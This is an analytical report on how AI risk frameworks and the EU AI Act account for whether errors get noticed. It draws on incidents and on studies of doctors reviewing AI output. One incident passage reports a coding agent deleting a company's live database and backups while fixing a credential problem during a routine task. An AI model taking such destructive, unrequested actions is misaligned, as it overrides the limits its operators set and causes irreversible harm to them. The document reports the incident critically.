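The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), is for public-sector teams that design, buy or run AI systems. A team identifies risks in nine categories, such as fairness, security and technical robustness. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two ratings to get a risk score. The team then compares the risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept.

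Detection has no separate rating, so a team can account for it only through the likelihood score, and the likelihood scale makes this difficult. A risk with a probability below 5% is "rare" and scores 1, while one above 80% is "almost certain" and scores 5, but the scale does not specify a period or a number of outputs. If a filing tool misplaces 1% of letters, an error is rare for any one letter, but the chance of at least one error in 300 letters is about 95%. With an impact of 3, the risk score could be 3 or 15, and neither score accounts for whether anyone finds the letter.

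The impact scale is more specific, and some of its measures depend on people noticing errors. For members of the public, a rise in complaints of less than 1% counts as negligible, and a rise of more than 8% counts as catastrophic. The disability claimant may never learn why she lost her benefit, so she may not complain about the filing. Other measures would capture the harm to her. For example, a delay in access of more than 24 hours also counts as catastrophic, and she could wait for weeks. CDDO lets the team either take the highest impact or weight the outcomes, and the first option is much safer for errors that generate no complaints.

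The toolkit's scale for contestability could even favour hidden errors. An organisation with a "minimal" appetite in this category accepts only projects that are very unlikely to be contested. People seldom contest decisions they do not know are wrong, so a system with hidden errors could meet this limit when one with obvious errors would not. CDDO is unlikely to have intended this, since it also asks teams whether people have accessible ways to seek redress.

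For invented or misleading content, CDDO suggests a policy that end users check the output for accuracy. It classes this as "transference", meaning that it shifts some or all of the liability to someone else. The label is accurate, because the policy changes who is to blame for a missed error but helps catch more errors only if users have the time and sources to check.

CDDO asks how a team will measure and monitor performance, and whether the user has a role in checking. It also suggests real-time alerts for when a live system performs differently than it did in testing. These alerts can reveal a system that is getting worse, but they will miss an error that was already present during testing, because the live results will match the test results.

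### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that helped introduce the idea, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards.

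In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind's thresholds mark the capabilities at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, although they may add other measures.

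Most of these thresholds are about misuse, where it makes sense to leave out how easily a user would notice an error. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon wants a correct answer and will not report getting one. Discovering a catastrophic harm afterwards is also of little use. A company therefore has good reason to act on what the model can do.

Detection still matters in these frameworks, but it means detecting dangerous capabilities. A company that tests a model carelessly may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold it has passed. METR found that seven of the twelve companies intended to test without underestimating a model's full capabilities, and that nine had committed to when or how often they would test.

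Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their model of good practice, if a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach a corresponding level. This is the same principle as requiring a minimum catch rate before a risky system goes into use.

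The companies' median score against that standard was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. A framework that copied the best company's practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

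These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also depend on the criteria that Stelling and colleagues chose, and a young industry will naturally score badly compared with nuclear power. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's comparison covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its *Published company policies* lists five newer versions from 2026, up to 3.4.

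### NVIDIA's hazard score

NVIDIA is an exception because its framework includes a score for detection. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process. The version that applies from August 2025 appears to be the latest. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but it uses the process for its other AI products.

The first stage rates a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5, and the highest of the three ratings determines its risk category. Retail is in category 1, health care in category 3 and defence in category 4. An agent that acts without user approval is in category 5, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. In categories 1 and 2, engineers only have to document their evaluation results.

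NVIDIA does not let ordinary safeguards lower a system's category. A system that helps a self-driving vehicle see its surroundings stays in category 3 even if its perception is perfect and it has backup systems. NVIDIA agrees with the European Commission that a promised check should not reduce the tier. A team can lower the category only by technically restricting the model to the conditions in which the team tested it.

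The second stage scores individual hazards from 1 to 64, using the formula "Risk = likelihood x severity x observability". Severity is the sum of two ratings, duration and speed of onset. Observability is the sum of detectability and predictability.

| Part of the score | Rating | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
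| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

A frequent, permanent and instantaneous hazard that arises at random from a latent (hidden) fault scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A very infrequent hazard that is transient, gradual, localised and easy to detect scores 1.

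Including observability can change which fault ranks as worse. Suppose the benefits office's filing tool sometimes misplaces a letter, which then stays in the wrong folder, and often crashes for a minute in full view of the staff. The misplaced letter might rate 2 for frequency and 4 for severity, and the crash 4 and 2.5. Multiplying these ratings makes the crash slightly worse, at 10 against 8. The observability score is higher when a fault is harder to notice. The misplaced letter is latent and random, so it scores 4, while the crash is random but obvious, so it scores 2.5. Multiplying by these scores gives 32 for the letter and 25 for the crash, which is surely the right order.

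Suppose the provider adds a list of documents to each file, which makes the misfiling easy to detect. The score for the letter falls from 32 to 20. The score should fall because the check is useful, but the size of the drop is arbitrary. If the list raised the catch rate from 20% to 90%, the harm would fall by almost 90%, while the score falls by less than 40%. Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact numbers mean little and recommend using them to compare risks. Their template may not follow the formula, since it gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, which no combination of the ratings can produce.

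A more serious flaw is that the severity rating does not measure how bad the harm is. A permanent misspelling and a permanent injury get the same rating if both happen instantly. The first stage takes the stakes into account through the intended use, but within a single medical product, the second stage could rank a trivial hazard and a fatal one equally.

Speed of onset is also a questionable guide, because people often notice a sudden change more easily than a slow one. Sudden faults get the highest rating, presumably because they leave no time to step in. A credit model that becomes slightly less accurate every month may do damage for years, yet its gradual onset lowers its score.

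The framework's biggest limitation is the order of its two stages. The first stage doesn't include detectability, and NVIDIA lists a completed detailed assessment as a condition only for categories 4 and 5. A model that sorts letters would probably fall into category 1 or 2, so its engineers might never score the misplaced letter, even though the formula would have given it a high score. To find hidden errors in apparently harmless products, a company would have to consider detectability before setting the category.

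Two other parts of the framework are worth copying. Teams must identify conditions that affect a model's predictions but that nobody can measure or label, because their tests will miss them. NVIDIA's testers also attack each automated safeguard separately with targeted examples. This resembles a test with seeded errors, but it measures how well software, rather than people, catches bad inputs and outputs.

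### The documents compared

| Document | What decides the tier or the extra duties | How would an error be noticed? | How deep must the review be? | Evidence that review works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria | Life opportunities, injury or human rights | Not asked | Not specified | Not asked |
| Microsoft's 2022 Standard, on oversight | Applies to every AI system | Partly: overseers must be able to interpret the system's behaviour | Not specified | Yes, but each team chooses its own pass mark |
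| Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 usage policies | Listed fields and high-stakes decisions | Not asked | Only who must review | Not asked |
| CDDO's toolkit | Likelihood × impact, compared with risk appetite | Partly, through questions about monitoring | Left to each organisation | For the AI system, but not for its reviewers |
| Frontier frameworks with capability thresholds | What the model can do | Mainly asked about capabilities, through testing | Varies, and covers the model more than single outputs | Seldom in measurable terms |
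| NVIDIA's framework | Highest rating for use, capability or autonomy | Yes, but only in the second stage | Only who must approve the model | For automated safeguards |

### Why the first questions are simple

Companies have a good reason to leave detection ratings out of their first questions. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about ten every working day. Employees without specialist knowledge answer a small set of factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements. The sensitive-use criteria must also work for a salesperson in a meeting with a customer. The salesperson can tell whether a product might affect someone's access to housing but cannot estimate how many of its errors a housing officer would catch.

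Even the physicists in the radiotherapy studies struggled to agree on how hard errors were to detect, so ratings from thousands of employees would mostly depend on who filled in the form. A simple question about stakes is quicker to answer and gives more consistent results. If it flags too many products, a specialist can clear the harmless ones.

This is a strong argument against asking salespeople to rate how hard errors are to notice, but a weaker one against asking them anything about detection. Some facts about detection are as easy to report as facts about stakes. For example, a salesperson usually knows whether the person who receives an output will also see the document it came from.

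Simple questions can also miss sensitive uses. Microsoft's reviewers examined more than 450 that year, but that count leaves out any that employees should have submitted and didn't. A company could estimate how many were missed by having specialists recheck a random sample of the products that nobody flagged. If they rechecked 200 out of 2,000 and found four sensitive uses, the company could expect about 40 among all 2,000. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to its routing process, which could include this kind of check.

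## Incidents: who noticed the error, when, and what tier the use was in

The EU AI Act and most companies' first screening questions sort AI by use and stakes. If that leaves a serious gap, the deployments in past incidents whose errors stayed hidden for a long time should often fall outside the high-risk tier.

Eight well-known cases allow a rough test. Most happened outside the EU, and all happened before the date when the Act's high-risk duties start to apply, so the EU class given for each is a judgement about how today's rules would treat a similar system.

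### Errors that took a statistical study to find

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it early. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

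*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

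Clinicians were the check on the model, but they could see only one of its two kinds of error. A nurse who answers a false alarm finds a patient without sepsis, but when the model misses a patient, nothing appears on the screen. A doctor who recognises the sepsis anyway treats it and has no particular reason to report that the software gave no warning. Someone therefore had to search for missed patients to learn how many there were.

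Epic reported from its own tests that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 63% in Michigan and 50% for a coin toss. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals bill for the sepsis their staff recognise, so a test against billing codes is least reliable for patients whose sepsis everyone missed.

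The results appeared in June 2021, about two and a half years after the first of the hospital stays. They do not show how many patients were harmed. A later study by researchers from Michigan and two other universities found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A good result in one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work well in another. In the EU, the model would almost certainly be classified as high-risk, because diagnostic software of this kind normally needs an outside assessment as a medical device.

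In the second case, also from American hospitals, health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients have worse access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

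An ordinary accuracy test would not have found the mistake, which was to treat cost as a measure of need. The developer had built the algorithm to predict cost, and Black and White patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same.

Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrollment and could see information from their medical records, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. No single case looked wrong, as with the care summaries that Rickman tested by swapping the patient's gender. Patients who were never offered extra help would seldom have known that a score had ruled them out.

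The patient data came from 2013 to 2015, so the error lasted for at least four years before anyone published it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Obermeyer's hope that developers will run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". If a European public health service used such an algorithm to decide who gets care, the system would probably be high-risk, and because it profiles people, it would not qualify for an exemption. The classification is less clear for a private hospital.

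Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of roughly 1% of some 13,000 short recordings. In one, a speaker described a boy and an umbrella, and the transcript went on to mention a knife and several killings. That error is easy to spot, but an invented drug name in a doctor's letter would be hard to notice.

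To find invented text, the researchers ran the same recordings through Whisper twice, several weeks apart, and looked for passages that differed, because invented text tends to change from run to run. People then compared those passages with the recordings. A reader who has only one transcript can't use this method.

Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had transcribed an estimated seven million visits, and that its maker, Nabla, erased the original audio for data safety. If one transcript in a thousand contained an invented passage, there would be 7,000 such transcripts, and nobody could now check them against the audio. The erasure also makes it hard to establish whether any particular patient was harmed. Neither of the EU's high-risk lists includes general transcription tools.

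### Errors that someone could look up

In March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge fined the lawyers who had filed the brief, and *Mata v. Avianca* became the best-known example of citing cases invented by AI, a very common error.

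Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such material. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of them involve people who represent themselves.

Lawyers and litigants are supposed to check their own citations, but the check that works comes from their opponents, who want the brief to fail and can look up every case in it. The judge can do the same. This checking takes time and money, and *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge's warning that the errors waste both for the court and the opposing party.

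It can also fail. Charlotin lists a Quebec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. He also lists a Georgia case in which the state's supreme court vacated a trial court's order, and his entry names both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. When a judge signs a ruling that cites an invented precedent, one of the two people most likely to catch the error has missed it.

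His counts have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, but that number may rise as he finds more decisions. Robert reports that he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline and does not consider the problem a major one.

That reading is reasonable, but the count depends on which errors courts notice. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, such as a case that does not exist, and only one consisted purely of misrepresenting a real case. It is at least as likely that courts miss many misrepresentations as that AI tools seldom make them, because a search exposes an invented case in seconds, while someone has to read a real case to see that it does not support the argument. Hicks warns of a mistake that is even harder to notice,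 an argument that hurts the client, which the opponent has every reason not to point out.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI intended to help judges or arbitrators research and apply the law as high-risk, but not research tools for lawyers. An invented precedent could therefore come from a high-risk system or from one that isn't, depending on which users the provider intended.

During the US war with Iran in the spring of 2026, a report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that a Special Operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified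 the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned boarding, when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They called the operation off while armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. One source told CNN that the intelligence report "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

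The second use of AI is the more instructive mistake because it removed the signs that the claim came from a chatbot while leaving the content unchanged. Readers of a standard report assume that someone has already weighed the evidence. Officials had to check the report's sources to find the error.

This case gives some support to classifying by stakes, because people did look again before doing something so dangerous, though very late. If the same chatbot had misidentified a cargo in a routine file on shipping companies, probably nobody would have looked again. The EU's tiers would not have applied to either report, since the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

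### Errors that people noticed but did not stop

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. To make the two comparable, it spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims a student benefit for six months while earning nothing. If her income is averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, which leaves her with 13 fortnights of apparently undeclared income and a debt to repay. Deanna Amato, whose test case ended the scheme's legal defence, had also worked for half of the financial year before she began studying. According to Austaxpolicy, she told the royal commission that the error in her debt was obvious.

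Robodebt therefore doesn't fit the expected pattern. Anyone who remembered when they had worked could easily notice the error. Not everyone could prove it, though. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, and few people keep payslips that long. Others presumably trusted the government's arithmetic and paid.

Australia's social services department had also seen the problem before the launch, and raised the need for a change in the law throughout January and February 2015, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales. After the launch, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The government stopped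 relying solely on averaging in November 2019, nearly five years after the first warnings.

By then Robodebt had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A$2,000 each. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that ministers had "dismissed or ignored" concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts. That statement comes from political opponents of the government that ran the scheme, but the long gap between the warnings and its end is not in dispute.

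Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, so Robodebt's use belongs in the high-risk tier. But dividing an annual income by 26 is ordinary automation, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover Robodebt at all. A more sophisticated system that made the same mistake would be high-risk.

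At Kenwood High School near Baltimore, the designated reviewers did their job almost perfectly. The school system uses Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns and sends possible sightings to trained safety staff. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times for the evening of 20 October:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert about a student.
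- 7:05–7:06: Three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on the student, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps. He is now in therapy, according to The Baltimore Banner.

The principal had received the alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

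Fifteen people received the original alert, including ten from the county police. One of the three people who cancelled it also worked with the police, so someone in the police department knew there was no gun 17 minutes before its officer arrived, but the people acting on the alarm did not find out. Principals received alerts only for information, but nothing stopped them from passing one on.

School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended, which is defensible because the software is meant to raise suspicions for people to check. Fewer than 1% of its thousands of alerts have required a call to the police. So many false alarms are acceptable only if a cancellation is at least as hard to miss as the alert.

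The system's tier under the EU AI Act is uncertain, but a provider would have a good case that it is not high-risk. Detecting objects in camera images is not biometric identification, and it doesn't fit any of the listed education uses. Annex III does include systems for dispatching police and other emergency services, but Omnilert sends its alerts to school staff first.

In the last case, someone could have noticed the error immediately and still been too late. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports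 that the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of chaos.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a reviewer to step in. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway, the hosting company, let a single command delete a volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand, although Leib reports that the data has since been restored.

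If the hosting company had kept deleted volumes for two days, the error would have been just as obvious, but PocketOS could have reversed it in minutes. A better reviewer would not have helped. Coding agents are on neither EU list.

### Which pattern holds

| Case | Error | Check in place | Time to notice, and who noticed | Harm | Probable EU class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | Missed 67% of sepsis cases at one hospital | Clinicians' own judgement | About two and a half years to publication; university researchers | Not measured | High-risk, as a medical device |
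| Health-cost algorithm | Treated cost as a measure of need | Doctors reviewed many patients before enrolment | At least four years; academic researchers | Fewer Black patients received extra help | High-risk in a public health service; otherwise unclear |
| Whisper transcripts | Invented passages | Whoever reads the transcript, sometimes without the audio | Months for the general problem, perhaps never for single errors; researchers | Hard to establish | Not high-risk |
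| Court filings | Invented cases and quotations | Author, opponent and judge | Two weeks in *Mata*; opponents and judges | Wasted time and money, fines, some rulings undone | Not high-risk for lawyers; high-risk if made for judges |
| Report on a Chinese ship | Misidentified cargo | No single standard for verification | Shortly before the boarding; officials | Narrowly avoided | Outside the Act |
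| Robodebt | Averaged income produced false debts | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Before launch by officials, often on receipt by recipients | More than A$750 million wrongly recovered, and severe distress | High-risk use, but probably not AI |
| School gun alert | Saw a possible gun where there was none | Trained safety staff | Two minutes; the designated reviewers | Police drew guns on a student | Probably not high-risk |
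| Deleted database | Agent deleted live data and backups | No confirmation step | Probably soon; the company | 30 hours of disruption | Not high-risk |

In this small set of incidents, use-based tiers cover hidden errors more often than obvious ones, which counts against the prediction that such tiers miss hidden errors. Errors went unnoticed longest in the sepsis model, the health-cost algorithm and Whisper, and the first two would probably be classed as high-risk. Most of the systems whose errors were noticed quickly would not be.

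But this count could easily change. If a regulator treated the transcription tool for doctors as a medical device, all three systems with long-hidden errors would be high-risk. If the health-cost algorithm served only private hospitals, only one of the three might be.

The two systems would also be in the tier because they concern health, but its duties might not have exposed their errors. Providers choose their own test metrics under Article 9, so Epic could have tested against billing codes and the developer of the health-cost algorithm against cost, and both systems could have passed. The Act's rules on examining training data for bias might have helped expose the second system's error, but only if someone had questioned whether cost was the right thing to predict.

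A better explanation for these cases is that errors came to light quickly when someone who stood to lose from them could compare the output with independent evidence. The airline's lawyers could check the law reports, and Amato knew when she had worked. A patient whom the sepsis model missed did not know there was a score. The doctors reviewing candidates for extra help had medical records, but no comparison between Black and White patients with equal scores. Readers of Nabla's transcripts no longer had the audio to check them against.

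We can infer little about either of these conditions from a use's field and stakes, which is the better argument against relying on field and stakes alone. But this explanation comes from the same eight cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

It also covers only part of the problem, because noticing an error doesn't always prevent harm. In Baltimore the reviewers caught the error within two minutes, which any measure of catch rates would count as a success, but the harm still followed. Robodebt's critics had good evidence but no power to stop the scheme. At PocketOS the harm was already done. To prevent harm, someone has to notice the error while there is still time to act and be able to get the operation called off. Of the eight cases, only the ship clearly met all of these conditions.

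In the table, designated reviewers caught the error as part of their normal duties only at Kenwood. This doesn't show that routine review seldom works, because the errors it stops seldom become public incidents. Reviewers may have stopped thousands of errors like these, and experiments can measure how often they do so far better than a list of failures can.

These eight cases are not a representative sample. They were chosen because they are well documented, which favours large harms, English-speaking countries and errors that someone eventually found. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the two hospital models predate today's language models. These cases are still useful because a false debt or an overlooked patient is no easier to find when the software is more advanced.

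### What incident records leave out

Larger collections of incidents should give better evidence, but they share the main bias because they also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Suppose two kinds of error each occur 100 times in a year, and people notice 90 of the first kind and 5 of the second. A database of every noticed error will show the first kind as 18 times as common, although the two are equally frequent.

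Incident databases also make errors look quicker to notice than they are. Suppose a batch of errors all take effect on 1 January, and people notice them at a steady rate over the next five years. The average time to notice an error is two and a half years. Someone who studies the database at the end of the first year will find only a fifth of the errors, and the average time to notice those is six months.

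A researcher could correct for some of this if databases consistently recorded when each error took effect and when someone noticed it, but the best-known ones do not.

The AI Incident Database collects news reports about each incident. It gives an incident date, and its reports have publication dates, but it has no standard field for when someone noticed the error. The gap between the incident date and the publication dates measures how long the incident took to reach the press. For the Chinese ship, that gap was several months, although officials had noticed the error before the boarding.

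Even the dates can be unreliable. One article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) puts the deletion on "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday. A mistake of one day hardly matters for a bias that lasted years, but it makes the date useless for timing the discovery of an error that someone may have noticed within minutes.

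The OECD uses AI to help write the entries in its incident monitor. The summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) gives how long the deletion and the outage lasted, but not when anyone noticed the error. It also reports significant data loss, but it is dated three days before Leib reported that the data was back. A researcher who relied on that summary to judge the harm would overstate how irreversible the error was.

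Charlotin's list gives the date of each court decision, the type of error and the penalty. It has no column for the filing date or for who noticed the error. Adding them would be laborious, but court records usually contain both, so the list could become one of the few large sources on how long it takes to notice errors.

The EU's reporting rules come closest to requiring a record of when an error was noticed. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

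An authority that enforces these deadlines needs to know when the provider became aware of the error. If its form also requires the date the error took effect, the authority can calculate how long the provider took to notice. Article 73 does not require that date. Its deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware, so a provider that doesn't look for errors won't miss a deadline.

The need to show a causal link also makes it hard to report errors that are visible only across many cases. When a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, the death looks like many other sepsis deaths, so nobody can tell from that one case whether the model is worse than its developer believes. The health-cost algorithm might never have produced a reportable incident, because one patient not being offered help would not have revealed the bias.

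The gun alert suggests that any reporting form should also include when the person acting on the output learned of the error. Kenwood High School would have reported two minutes on a form that covered only when someone first noticed, but the principal learned of the cancellation after the police had been to the school.

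## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

In experiments, researchers can count the errors that incident records leave out, because they know where the errors are. They either plant errors in the work or compare the AI's draft with the version a reviewer approved.

Many rules depend on how often human reviewers catch AI errors. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, published a policy that holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Ashoo (2026) quotes the policy in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* and asks whether doctors can still do the checking it calls for.

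### Discharge summaries and patient messages

In October 2026, researchers reported a trial that randomly assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates. An AI model drafted the other group's documents, which doctors could edit before signing. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

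The model made the errors itself. It added something the child's records did not support in 22 places, and doctors removed 18 of these additions (82%). It spelled out an abbreviation wrongly in another 22 places, and doctors caught only 6 of these errors (27%).

The difference probably comes from what the doctor sees. In medical notes, "BS" can stand for bowel sounds, breath sounds or blood sugar. If the model turns "BS normal" into "bowel sounds normal" when the doctor had listened to the child's chest, the sentence reads well and no longer contains the ambiguous abbreviation. A doctor who saw the child can more easily notice when a note describes an examination that never took place.

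Overall, the doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%, but that rate would not hold if a hospital switched to a better model that made only two unsupported additions and still got 22 abbreviations wrong. Doctors who checked just as carefully would catch only about a third of that model's errors. They would miss about 16 errors instead of 20, even though the model made 20 fewer.

The missed errors seem to have done little damage. Raters judged that none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records was seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-drafted documents as well as the conventional ones. But with no serious errors found in 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that tracked only edits would have thought its reviewers were doing well.

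Doctors did worse in a 2025 simulation. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, with errors planted in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

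On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor caught them all, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in.

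The doctors could have caught these errors, since they had the patient's message in front of them and a primary-care doctor should recognise a possible blood clot. They apparently didn't check deeply enough, perhaps because they thought they didn't need to. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. But all 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

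### When wrong advice changes a diagnosis

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether AI leads people into errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. Half the doctors received its original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

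Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the flawed advice affected scores only on those three cases, it lowered them by about 28 points.

The doctors could ignore the AI, and they had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. But the comparison group had good AI advice, not no advice, so some of the difference may be help that the other doctors didn't get. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its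 baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (That figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.)

The largest effects come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.

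The researchers had made up the AI product, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate for software that a hospital would buy. A hospital therefore can't use the study to predict how many cancers its radiologists will miss. The study does show that a wrong suggestion can override the judgement of radiologists looking at the same image.

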